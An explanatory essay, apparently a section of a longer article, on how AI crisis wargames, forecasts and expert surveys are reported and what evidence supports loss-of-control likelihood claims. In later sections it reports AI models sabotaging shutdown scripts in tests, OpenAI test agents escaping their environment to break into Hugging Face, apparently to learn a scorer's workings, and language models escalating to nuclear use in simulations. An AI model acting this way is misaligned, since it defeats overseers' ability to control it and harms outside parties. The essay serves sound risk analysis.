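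This affects experts too. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2017, first printed in 2001), Tetlock and Lebow found that professional observers of world politics who were strongly committed to a general theory, and who preferred settled explanations, were more likely to reject the idea that events had nearly turned out differently. An economist who is sure that competition always limits companies, or an engineer who is sure that operators can always cut the power, might dismiss an AI crisis for similar reasons.

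But Tetlock and Lebow also warn that experts who work hard at imagining how history might have gone otherwise risk giving too much probability to too many alternatives. Schelling warned planners against treating the unfamiliar as improbable, and players can make the reverse mistake. After two hours with rogue agents, the idea of them is familiar, and a player may take that familiarity as a sign that they are probable.

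The laboratory results are consistent with both worries. The forecasters in Istanbul gave a higher probability to the story with an invasion of Poland, so the two averages couldn't both be right, but we can't tell from this which one was wrong. The invasion may have made a break in relations seem too likely, or the people who didn't read about Poland may have overlooked the most obvious way for a break to happen. The same uncertainty applies to the doctors who underestimated "none of the above" relative to their colleagues. A list that includes appendicitis may well have improved their judgment.

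Medical researchers had published how often patients like the heart attack patient lived or died. All four groups of physicians gave estimates above those frequencies, so they clearly overestimated. Nobody has such figures for loss of control, so we can't check estimates of it the same way.

### How to tell correction from inflation

Organizers could still learn a good deal by asking players for numerical estimates of the crisis's likelihood before and after a game. An increase alone would be hard to interpret. If the game is correcting an oversight, players who had never considered the path to the crisis should raise their estimates most, while specialists who had already thought it through should hardly change theirs. If the specialists' estimates rise just as much after a scripted game that contained nothing new to them, the game is probably inflating their estimates.

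A better test would use the fact that many endings are scripted. Suppose an organizer gives 200 officials the same briefing and the same first turn, then splits them at random into two groups. In one group, the agents spread around the world, and in the other a shutdown stops them. She tells everyone that the designers wrote both endings in advance and that a coin toss decided who would get which. The coin toss contains no information about AI, so the two groups should give about the same estimate of the real risk. If the first group's average is 9 percent and the second group's is 4 percent, the ending has influenced their estimates when it shouldn't have.

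She could add a third group who only read a plain list of the facts in the briefing. If their average estimate rises from 2 percent to 4 percent, the facts alone can produce an increase of that size. If the players' estimates rise further, the excitement of the game may have swayed them, or they may have understood the facts better by using them. The comparison can't fully separate these explanations, but asking for estimates again six months later might help, since the excitement should fade sooner than an understanding of how shutdowns fail.

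Asking everyone about an unrelated disaster, such as a major earthquake, would also help. If the game raises players' estimates for earthquakes too, it has probably just made them more anxious. In a survey about COVID-19, people who overestimated the share of Americans with red hair were also more pessimistic about the disease, which suggests that some people give high numbers to anything rare. Comparing each player's answers before and after the game would control for this tendency.

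None of these tests would reveal the true risk. If it were 10 percent, the officials who saw the agents spread would be more accurate, with their estimate of 9 percent, than those who saw them stopped, even though the scripted ending had given them no good reason for that estimate.

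## How claims change between reports, news coverage and debates

Most people learn about an AI crisis game secondhand, often from a single sentence that has no room for the scenario, the rules and the list of players. Leaving out these details sometimes makes the claim stronger than the original. For example, a report that something happened in a few runs may become a claim that it will probably happen in the real world.

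Four well-known cases show where claims can change. In some of them, the claim changed before any journalist or politician repeated it, either between the body of a report and its summary or between the start and end of a paragraph.

### Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues give a one-sentence justification for writing a scenario about rogue AI. They write that although it is "unclear how such a risk might manifest", its potential size "is often described as very large".

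Someone who wanted RAND's authority behind a warning could use only the second half of the line and write that RAND considers the risk very large. Many readers would take this to be about probability. But RAND is reporting other people's views, and "size" here probably means how bad the outcome could be. A sceptic could cite the same line, use only the first half, and write that RAND has no idea how AI would ever get out of control.

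The report begins with a list of key takeaways, which is probably all that many readers look at. One takeaway is that "many participants" thought the United States would need secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure. According to the body of the report, players discussed backup systems in all four runs, but the point about secure communications came from players in one run, who thought a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. No run had more than 14 players, so at most 14 of the 50 participants made this argument. The takeaway combines the two needs in one sentence, so it isn't exactly false, but a reader would assume that both had equally broad support.

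The designers had asked the players to discuss attribution, and another of RAND's takeaways is that attribution "emerged as a key analytical need". Someone who copied only that takeaway into a briefing would present the designers' question as RAND's discovery.

The report's verbs also make it easy to strengthen a claim by accident. Smith and colleagues write that participants "noted" that the government's ability to shut down cyber-physical systems was poor. "Noted", like "pointed out" and "recognized", suggests that what follows is true, whereas "said" and "argued" do not. Someone summarizing the sentence might therefore drop the participants and write that the government's ability is poor, without noticing that the claim has changed. The exercise never tested that ability. The players may well be right, since some were officials who would know, but writers who want to state the players'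 opinion as fact should check it with the agencies responsible.

The word "likely" can also mislead when quoted outside the game. In turn 2, players in every run discussed how critical infrastructure was "likely to have been heavily compromised", but they meant an imaginary country a week after an imaginary attack. In a national security memo, the same words would be a forecast.

Smith and colleagues report the most alarming takeaway more carefully. They write that many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI because the agents had spread so far in the scenario. A writer who repeats this needs to include the reason, because the designers decided how far the agents would spread.

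The report makes one claim about what is likely in the real world, but it doesn't come from the games. Smith and colleagues think US policy on AGI is more likely to develop through crises and specific incidents than mainly through rules made in advance. They cite an earlier working paper by Joel Predd, who co-wrote the report, and give this view as a reason for running the exercises. Anyone who wrote that "RAND's games show AI policy will be made in a crisis" would be reporting the project's starting assumption as its result.

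RAND's short descriptions of the project are as cautious as the report itself. On RAND's web page for the report, Smith and colleagues present the exercise as a way to understand how the United States should respond to and prepare for "potential" developments in AI. Girven, introducing the series, calls the exercises "a growing empirical base" and specifies that they provide evidence about the human side of policy, meaning how people reason and sometimes falter when technology moves quickly. He also writes that the policy area is "still largely speculative". A journalist could be equally careful by adding a few words: "In four exercises, players who were told that rogue AI agents had spread worldwide wanted a way to shut down infected machines."

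### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, written by the facilitators of Intelligence Rising, goes from describing play to assessing the causes of war within one paragraph. The paragraph begins with players stealing AI model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or secret algorithms, which was "one of the most common things seen in all games". The thefts were often secret, and the victims frequently found out late in the game that all their earlier successes might have been for nothing.

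The facilitators then write that no real cyberattack has yet caused a "Sputnik moment", a shock like the one the Soviet Union gave the United States by launching the first satellite in 1957. If such a shock comes too late in the race, they think the losing side is unlikely to catch up. They end the paragraph by claiming that failing to secure AI systems is "one of the most likely catalysts" for conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race, unless countries develop safe AI together in a project like the Large Hadron Collider.

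Most readers will probably think the last sentence is about real wars, because the Large Hadron Collider is not in the game and the paper's stated aim is to provide foresight for policymakers and others. A generous reader could take the sentence as another description of the games, since the facilitators' word "endgame" comes from gaming.

Even then, the claim is only about which cause of a war is most likely, not how likely a war is. Suppose an AI race has a 2 percent chance of ending in war, and stolen secrets would set off 30 percent of those wars. Theft could then be the most likely cause, although the chance of a war caused by theft would be only 0.6 percent. Someone who repeated the claim as "stolen AI secrets will probably lead to war" would be putting that chance above 50 percent and dropping the condition about an international project.

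The facilitators offer some evidence from outside the games, but it mostly supports the earlier steps of the argument. They cite work by Nevo and colleagues (2024) on the security of model weights, which is relevant to whether thieves could steal them but not to how the victim would respond. In a footnote they discuss Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and call it perhaps the most impressive cyberattack by a state so far, but "woefully modest" compared with the kind they have in mind. Stuxnet shows that states will use cyberattacks against a rival's most valued projects. But Iran didn't start a war over it, so if anything it is evidence against the final step from a cyberattack to war.

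For that step, the facilitators rely on what they saw in their games and on a general argument. They argue that a country falling behind might see its rival's AI as a threat to its existence and attack before the rival can deploy it. This argument deserves attention, and readers can assess it without playing a game. But the role of theft is less clear. A country that steals its rival's best model has caught up, so it may have less reason to attack, while the victim may have more, especially if it was about to win. The facilitators don't explain in this paragraph which side would start the war.

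The study's questions may have encouraged the facilitators to combine evidence from play with their views about the world. They were asked which storylines recur in the game, what decision-makers need to hear about AI over the next ten years, and how their own perspectives had changed. The sentence about likely catalysts is part of their answer to the third question. It can accurately be cited as an informed opinion that three experienced facilitators formed after running many games, but not as a result of 43 games.

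A similar change occurs on a smaller scale in the paper's table of recurring themes. One theme is labelled "Supply chain disruptions slow but don't stop AI and cause instability", but in the description beside it, disruptions to the supply of computer chips only "tend to" slow progress. In the game, each team has a score for its capacity to do AI research, and the facilitator decides how many points a disruption removes. Whether progress slows or stops depends partly on that decision, so a reader who copied only the label would turn a result of the game's scoring into a general rule about AI.

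Elsewhere, the facilitators qualify their observations well. They report that someone championed AI safety in almost every game, but add that this could reflect the players' own biases or a cynical attempt to gain influence. They write that pausing AI development often prevented catastrophe in their games, but that such caution is "perhaps less realistic". They also note that their games assumed a new chip factory in Arizona would be producing by 2026 or 2027, and that 2028 now looks more accurate. Losing Taiwan's factories could therefore hurt American companies more than it did in the games.

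The facilitators posted *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* as a preprint in October 2024, and the journal *Futures* published it in February 2025 after peer review. The sentence about likely catalysts is the same in both versions. Critics have faulted other AI scenarios for lacking peer review, but this paper's reviewers either didn't notice that the sentence turns a finding about the games into a claim about the real world or didn't object to it.

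### AI 2027

Unlike these two cases, AI 2027 was a forecast from the beginning. Published in 2025, it is a detailed story about how companies might build superhuman AI within a few years, with two alternative endings. The summary on its website calls the story the authors' "best guess", based on trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback, among other things.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, describes the games' contribution in one sentence, which says that experience from "more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of different people" informed the scenario. A teaching guide also called *AI 2027* says there were roughly 25 exercises, which is consistent with "more than a dozen". If each exercise had 8 to 14 players, as the AI Futures Project's current one does, 25 exercises would have involved 200 to 350 people, which fits "hundreds" better than the total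 for 12 or 13 exercises would.

The word "informed" leaves open how much the games mattered. They could have helped the forecasters imagine how a president might react to a stolen model, or when a company would hide a problem from the government. They are much less likely to have shown how fast AI will improve, because the organizers of such games usually decide that. The dates more likely came from the trend extrapolations, so someone who says that wargames predict superhuman AI in 2027 is probably attributing to the games the part of the forecast they could inform least.

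The games and the forecast can also seem to confirm each other merely because they share assumptions. AI 2027 drew on earlier exercises, and the AI Futures Project then based the speed of AI progress in its current exercise on that forecast. If players of the current exercise say that events went much as AI 2027 describes, they have learned little about whether the forecast is right. A journalist who cited the forecast and the exercise as two independent warnings would be counting some of the same assumptions twice.

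People who discussed AI 2027 both strengthened and weakened its claims. Manuel, who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum with a co-author's permission, introduced it as the most well-researched report he knew of on a "plausible" AGI risk scenario. Calling a scenario plausible is a weaker claim than calling it a best guess, since contradictory scenarios can all be plausible. But he copied the authors' summary below this, so readers could see the original claim.

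The host of a podcast from Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, changed the claim in the other direction when he asked Daniel Kokotajlo, "what future can we expect?" He then asked for the best and worst cases in the report. Kokotajlo replied that AI 2027 was one of many possible futures, and the one that "seems most likely to us". He added that the real future would probably be quite different in many ways. His answer restored the claim to its original strength, but someone who saw only a clip of the question might not have known that it needed correcting.

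Kokotajlo's phrase is easy to misunderstand, because the most likely future can still be very unlikely. Suppose someone divides the future into 200 detailed stories and gives one a 2 percent chance and each of the others about 0.5 percent. The first is about four times as likely as any other, but there is still a 98 percent chance that it won't happen. A forecaster who calls a story his best guess is comparing it with equally detailed stories, so readers can't infer that he thinks it is more than 50 percent likely.

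In a LessWrong post also titled *AI 2027*, a reviewer who had played the wargame and commented on the website before publication described the scenario as an attempt at a "baseline or median" one. A median is different from a best guess. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, and 45 percent later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, the year the total passes 50 percent. If a newspaper called 2027 her median, readers would think she gave superhuman AI about a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of that year, when she gave it only 30 percent.

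The reviewer also added a condition that others could easily drop when repeating his claim. He wrote that the scenario doesn't assume anything especially strange, "only that trend lines keep going". This makes the claim partly conditional, so a reader could accept it while doubting that the trends will continue.

The teaching guide keeps the claims at their original strength. It describes the scenario to students as a best guess rather than a forecast based on how often similar things have happened in the past. It also makes clear that neither ending is a recommendation.

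### Payne's nuclear crises

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in which language models played against each other in simulated nuclear crises. The games were not about loss of control, but the reporting on them is relevant here because the study contained a number that fitted easily into a headline.

The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two nuclear-armed states and chose actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The rules included accidents, in which an action turned out more severe than the model had chosen. Payne ran 21 games, and in 20 of them (95 percent) at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons meant for the battlefield. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent, although the models sometimes reduced the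 level of violence.

Headline writers turned this into the claim that AI war games almost always escalate. That is a fair summary of Payne's own 21 games. If we treat the games as independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of nuclear use runs from about 76 percent to nearly 100 percent, so another set of games with the same models and rules would probably also produce a high rate.

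The headline is much less reliable as a statement about AI war games in general. In the War on the Rocks experiment with a border dispute, language models used nuclear weapons in only one of the three versions. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when there was no fixed end, but escalated much more readily when there was a deadline. An experimenter could probably raise or lower the rate by changing how many games had deadlines.

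"Escalate" can mean anything from making a sharper threat to destroying cities, and a reader who sees it beside the word "nuclear" will probably imagine the destruction of cities. Payne's games often included the use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield, but they seldom reached a strategic nuclear attack.

The claim changes most if a reader takes 95 percent as the chance that AI would start a nuclear war. In the games, the models could use nuclear weapons because Payne gave them that power. In the real world, a government would first have to either let a model make that decision or follow its advice without much thought. We can't learn from Payne's games how likely either is.

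Payne himself mostly wrote about how the models reasoned. He found that they tried to deceive each other and considered what their opponents believed. He also argued that simulations with AI are a powerful tool for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning. In War on the Rocks, League and Dawson also call for researchers to calibrate AI players and the games they play.

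The result behind the headlines was newsworthy. Payne found that three widely used language models did not share the strong human reluctance to use nuclear weapons, which someone might have assumed they would learn from human writing. An official considering one of these models as a crisis adviser would have good reason to test it first, even if she had no idea how likely a nuclear war was.

### Sorting the changes

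The changes in these four cases are of several kinds:

| Kind of change | Original | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping conditions | Three models, playing under particular rules, used nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games | AI war games almost always escalate |
| Reading a count as a probability | Theft was "one of the most common things seen in all games" | Poor security is "one of the most likely catalysts" of war |
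| Turning "could" into "will" | A best guess at what superhuman AI's impact "might look like" | "What future can we expect?" |
| Reporting a stipulation as a finding | The designers hid the attacker and asked players about attribution | Attribution "emerged as a key analytical need" |
| Making a group sound larger | Players in one run argued for secure communications | "Many participants" thought they were needed |
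| Weakening a forecast | The authors' "best guess" | A "plausible" scenario |

Dropping conditions is probably the hardest change to avoid, because a short sentence has to leave something out. *The Loss of Control Playbook* analyses threats by factors outside the AI model, such as where and why someone deploys a system, what resources and opportunities it has to affect the world, and what it has permission to do. A journalist could use the same list to decide which conditions to keep in a sentence about a game. For Payne's study, the most important one is permission, and a journalist could include it in a few extra words by writing "AI models given control of nuclear weapons" instead of "AI".

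Readers can usually tell when a count has been reported as a probability by checking what the number is a percentage of. A percentage of games isn't yet a claim about the world. Stipulations are much harder to detect, because the reader has to find out what the designers wrote before play.

These changes also differ in how harmful they are. The Lawfare host's question was a conversational opening, and Kokotajlo corrected it immediately. The phrase about "many participants" might lead an official to give slightly higher priority to secure communications, which may be worth having anyway. A reader who believes that stolen secrets will probably lead to nuclear war could make much worse decisions, such as supporting a pre-emptive attack on a rival's laboratories.

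Four cases can't show how often claims change. All four are prominent, and people may repeat prominent games more carelessly than obscure ones, or more carefully because the authors are watching. Cases in which a claim changed are also more interesting to write about. To measure how often it happens, a researcher could collect every mention of a set of game reports in a year's news stories, policy papers and legislative hearings, and draw a random sample of 200. Two people could then separately rate the strength of each claim and of the original sentence. If 40 of the 200 mentions were stronger than the original, the estimate would be 20 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The researcher would also need to count weakened claims, or she would learn only about the errors that make AI sound more dangerous.

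### Dismissing a game as fiction

An invented game or scenario can expose real problems in a plan, but some critics make the opposite mistake and dismiss it because someone made it up. Nobody died in Los Angeles, and no company has lost control of AI in the way these stories describe, but contingency plans are written for events that haven't happened yet. The players in Robot Insurgency found that their plans for a Chinese attack conflicted with their plans for a rogue AI, and that conflict would remain even if every detail about the agents turned out to be wrong.

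Calling the story in AI 2027 fiction also leaves most of its forecast unanswered. AI 2027 reports using trend extrapolations and expert feedback as well as games. A critic who thinks the games are worthless still has to explain why the trends will slow down or why the experts are mistaken. Many people have good arguments for one or the other, and these are much more useful than an objection to the format.

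Critics can also present an author's candor about errors as an admission that a forecast is useless. Kokotajlo, for example, says that AI 2027 will obviously be wrong in many ways, but any detailed forecast will get some details wrong. A hurricane almost never follows exactly the most likely path that meteorologists draw, and people who live near that path are still right to prepare.

Readers can also easily misread a report that gives no probability. Smith and colleagues don't estimate how likely a robot insurgency is, and a sceptic might conclude that RAND thinks it is unlikely. They could have left out an estimate because they think the probability is low, because they think nobody knows it, or because they didn't need one to study how officials would respond. Their report supports the last two explanations, since they describe AGI as hypothetical and its effects as very uncertain, and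 they asked how to respond.

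## What evidence supports a likelihood claim

RAND gave no probability for the crisis in Robot Insurgency, so a claim that such a crisis is likely needs other evidence. If past wargames had usually predicted events correctly, that record would be a reason to trust the next one. Other possible evidence includes forecasters' probability estimates and what real AI agents have already done.

### The record of past wargames

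Anyone can check a weather forecaster's record. If it rained on about 70 percent of the days she gave a 70 percent chance of rain, people can rely on her next 70 percent forecast. Nobody has compiled a record like this for wargames. The closest is *Professional Wargaming* (Curry, 2020), a set of case studies in which a British wargame historian compares declassified games with later events and with each other.

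Curry compared four sets of game rules that Western armies used in the Cold War. The chance that a Soviet T-62 tank destroys a stationary British tank 750 metres away was 6, 50, 69 or 96 percent, depending on the rules, so they could not all have been right. Differences in turn length don't explain the gap, because the 96 percent is for a single shot and the 6 percent is for 30 seconds of combat.

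Other games left out a decisive supply problem. While playing a hobby game that tracked supplies, Curry noticed that the Soviet side never had enough trucks. Before 1973, a Soviet tank division had about 250 supply vehicles, compared with 1,500 by 1980. He calculates that until the mid-1970s, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would have run out of supplies in three days if NATO had resisted. He found no sign of this problem in the professional games he could check, although most such games are still classified or lost.

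To score games fairly, someone has to write down in advance what would count as a hit, and by what date. Curry counts a 2003 board game about Ukraine as a miss because it assumed that Russia would send perhaps 150,000 troops and that NATO would immediately match them, while the war that began in 2014 was much smaller. But in 2022, two years after Curry's article, Russia invaded with about as many troops as the game had assumed. NATO sent no army to meet them, so the game then looked half right.

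Curry concludes that professional games misjudge the future more often than not. His selected cases can't establish that, and he calls for studies of much larger samples. He also thinks games are invaluable for training, and one of his successful examples suggests how a game could become trustworthy for forecasting too. From 1942 to 1945, a Royal Navy team re-enacted recent U-boat attacks on convoys, worked out a better way to hunt the submarines, and taught it to escort commanders. The team then used reports from the Atlantic to check how well the new tactics worked. Designers of games about loss of control can't correct their games this way, because no such crisis has happened.

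### Nimitz's one exception

Defenders of wargaming often quote Nimitz's remark about the Naval War College's games, that only the kamikazes came as a surprise. Curry dates the speech to 1950, but an essay from the Hoover Institution, citing the college's archives, dates it to 1960. Either way, Nimitz was speaking years after the war, to students at a college he had attended. The Hoover essay calls the remark part of a "myth" about the games.

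Curry's comparison of the college's 1936 rules with the actual war suggests other surprises. The rules were written for a decisive battle between big ships, fought mostly by day, with aircraft in a minor role and no convoys. In the war, aircraft dominated, most gun battles took place at night, and convoys were important. The rules also left out Japan's Long Lance torpedo, with its range of 20,000 metres. American officers didn't realize until 1943 that it could reach so far, and blamed submarines for some of the hits.

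Curry warns against judging the games by their rules alone, since designers have to cover battles they don't expect and can't include weapons nobody has told them about. The Hoover essay also credits the games with pushing the Navy to invest in aircraft carriers, so the players can't have ignored aircraft. Still, Jon Scott Logel of the Naval War College writes in another Hoover Institution essay that the games produced leaders who could win a war "fundamentally different from what they had anticipated". He thinks the games succeeded by teaching officers how to think, not by predicting the war.

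The kamikaze campaign, the one miss that Nimitz admitted, did heavy damage. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1946) attributes to it the overwhelming majority of American naval losses in the Pacific from February 1945 onward. In those seven months, American naval forces there suffered almost twice as many casualties as in any comparable earlier period.

But suppose Nimitz was exactly right and 49 of the war's 50 important developments, or 98 percent, had come up in a game. Suppose the games had also contained 951 developments that never happened. Then only 49 of the 1,000 developments in the games, or about 5 percent, came true. An officer in 1938 who saw one of them in a game could not have known whether it would happen, so even this record would have justified giving it only about a 5 percent chance.

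Nimitz's remark is about the share of real events that had already appeared in the games (the 98 percent), but someone who cites a game as a forecast needs the share of gamed events that later happened (the 5 percent). Playing the war "in so many different ways", as Nimitz put it, raises the first figure and tends to lower the second. The same is true of AI crisis games. Players have imagined a great many crises since 2018, and some will resemble whatever happens next. Organizers could publish a dated list of the main events in every run, so that people can later count the misses as well as the hits.

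### Surveys that ask for a number

Without a record, the usual substitute is to ask people who know the subject. A game can supply the question. For example, someone could turn Robot Insurgency into this one: "What is the probability that, before the end of 2030, AI agents under nobody's control will attack US infrastructure, kill at least 26 people, and still be active a week later?" The question specifies an event, a threshold and a deadline, and forecasters can answer it without having played the game.

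The best-known surveys are about other events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts who make forecasts every month. The panel had 339 experts when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see the group's answers in between. In 2023, the organization AI Impacts asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Later studies still use that question.

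| Survey | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 1,321 researchers | AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | AI drives an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050 | Median 62% |
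| MIT and Queensland, 272 experts | A given AI risk has a catastrophic outcome within five years, if nobody acts | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

The 62 percent forecast is the easiest to misuse as the chance of a rogue AI attack, because its threshold of 50 deaths is close to the scale of the first attack in Robot Insurgency. The forecasters were also thinking of accidental errors in infrastructure systems, autonomous weapons, transport accidents, and people deliberately using AI for harm. Superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, gave the same event 70 percent, and members of the public gave it 35 percent.

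The Delphi results need similar care. According to the University of Queensland (2026), a catastrophic outcome means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level of severity that applied. An expert who expected huge financial losses and no deaths could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected more than a million deaths. But Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". The experts also thought that with practical precautions, only 5 of the 24 risks would stay above 10 percent.

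A median can also hide disagreement, so writing that "experts put the risk at 10 percent" suggests a consensus that the median can't establish. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean is more than three times the median because some researchers gave much higher probabilities than most. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives medians but not the spread of the experts' answers.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organizers report that they assigned different versions of the extinction questions at random, and that at least 95 percent of respondents answered some version of each type. They were replying to critics who claimed that only a handful of people had answered. The wording of a question can affect the answers. In the 2022 edition, researchers asked only about people failing to control AI gave a median of 10 percent, while those asked about AI in general gave 5 percent. The narrower event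 can't be more probable, so naming a cause may have inflated the estimate, as it did in the laboratory studies. But many people answer 5 or 10 percent to such questions, so a few different answers could also have moved the median from 5 to 10.

Close agreement isn't always a good sign either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The median was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than among human experts. Almost all the models gave loss of control as the most likely cause. But the models learned from much of the same writing, which probably includes discussions of the survey itself, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 experts would be.

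Forecasters also have track records, which are easier to check than a wargame's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reviews one of the panel's predictions, in which the median expert expected the best AI systems to solve 14 percent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026. The institute says recent results suggest the experts were substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to take the rapid scenario more seriously, and with it the 10 percent figure rather than the 2 percent one. But an error about programming doesn't show that the experts are wrong about catastrophe, and nobody can yet check a forecast about deaths by 2100.

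### Why not ask the players?

A study of a public talk suggests what might go wrong with surveying players right after they have spent hours thinking about the crisis. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled an audience at Harvard before and after Soares argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35. Both polls used AI Impacts' question, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

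Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Answers shifted most among people who had known little about the subject, by 12 percentage points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answer, and two lowered it.

The talk may have corrected newcomers' oversights or merely swayed them, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt social pressure to give a higher number afterward. There was no comparison group that might have separated these explanations. A scripted game should worry us more than a talk, because the speaker at least gives reasons for thinking the danger is real, while the game's designers may just assume it.

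Who attends an event can affect the average answer more than what happens there. The audience's average was 50.5 percent before Soares spoke, compared with 16.2 percent among AI Impacts' researchers, and the event added only about 6 points. The extra instruction and the later date explain some of that gap, but people who attend a talk about extinction are probably more worried than most. Many players of AI crisis games choose to take part for similar reasons. Organizers who want a usable estimate should therefore ask players before the briefing, and put the same question to forecasters uninvolved in the game.

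### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Before then, someone who doubted that an agent would attack an outside company without permission could say it had only happened in stories.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a distinction from military intelligence between indicators and indications. An indicator is a behaviour that would, in theory, signal that people are losing control of an AI. An indication is a documented case of that behaviour. The paper reports indications for all seven of its indicators, many of them from laboratory experiments. For example, when Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model that its environment was about to shut down, the model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions made sabotage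 less common, but some models still did it.

The six-step story about a rogue agent from earlier can now be compared with real events:

| Step | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| A company deploys an agent that could keep itself running without help | Not established by these cases |
| The agent tries to copy itself to computers outside the company | Models have tried this in artificial tests |
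| It gets past the company's safeguards | OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 |
| It finds servers to run on | The agents got into outside servers, but staying there and running on them is harder |
| Nobody notices for a week | Hugging Face noticed within days, but OpenAI took longer to trace the attack |
| Every attempt to shut it down fails | Models have sabotaged shutdown scripts in tests, but not defeated a determined company |

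The fifth step resembles Robot Insurgency. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face, the victim, had disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI learned of its agents' probable role. Players in RAND's game also waited a week to learn who was responsible.

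However, the motive seems to have been different. METR, which tests AI models, concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scorer worked. An agent that breaks into a server to do well on a test might not resist being switched off afterwards.

Someone who gave each of the six steps in this story a 70 percent chance would have given the whole story about 12 percent. If she now treats the third step as certain, she should raise that to about 17 percent. She might raise it further if she thinks that agents able to break into Hugging Face would also be good at the later steps. But nobody has seen all six steps happen together, and we can't tell from the incident how probable that is.

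A single reported escape doesn't show how often agents break out. One escape in 20 tests of similar agents would be a rate of 5 percent, and one in 100,000 would be 0.001 percent. AI companies could make incident reports far more informative by including how many tests they ran without an incident.

Even classifying the Hugging Face break-in is difficult. Five months before it happened, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, but they took no position on which level applied at the time. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research or controlled evaluations, while the signs of level 4 include measurable harm. The break-in began in an evaluation and ended on a real company's servers, so it has features of both levels.

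### Words with numbers attached

Once someone has a probability, she still has to put it into words that readers will understand the way she does. Two official scales are useful models. One is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US intelligence analysts, and the other is in the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives the scientists who write its reports.

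| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance / exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |

The scales differ in some common cases. An intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60 percent chance "likely," but a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not." The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely." A writer who uses either scale should therefore name it or print the number beside the word.

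Stating the number is especially important for disasters. The panel's median estimate is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people if AI progress is rapid. On the intelligence scale, that is "very unlikely", and many readers would take the phrase to mean they needn't worry.

Both scales keep the probability of an event separate from confidence in the estimate. An analyst can judge an attack unlikely but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one new source. Directive 203 tells analysts not to put the two in the same sentence, since readers easily confuse them. In The Strategy Bridge, Mark Jones quotes Matt Caffrey's observation that wargame reports still rarely include any statement of confidence. Jones wants them to describe the range of possible outcomes and how often each occurs. He goes too far when he suggests that leaders before the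 Gulf War could have relied on a casualty estimate if half of the simulations had produced it, since running more simulations doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

A writer describing an AI crisis game can avoid most overclaiming by following a few rules:

1. Say what the players did or thought, and what the designers had told them.
2. Use "could" about the real world only with evidence that the path is open in real systems.
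3. Use "likely" only for a probability from outside the game, and say who estimated it and when.
4. Give the event and the deadline exactly as the forecasters had them.
5. Put confidence in a separate sentence.

This invented sentence breaks most of them: "RAND's war games show that rogue AI agents are likely to cripple American infrastructure and that Washington could not stop them."

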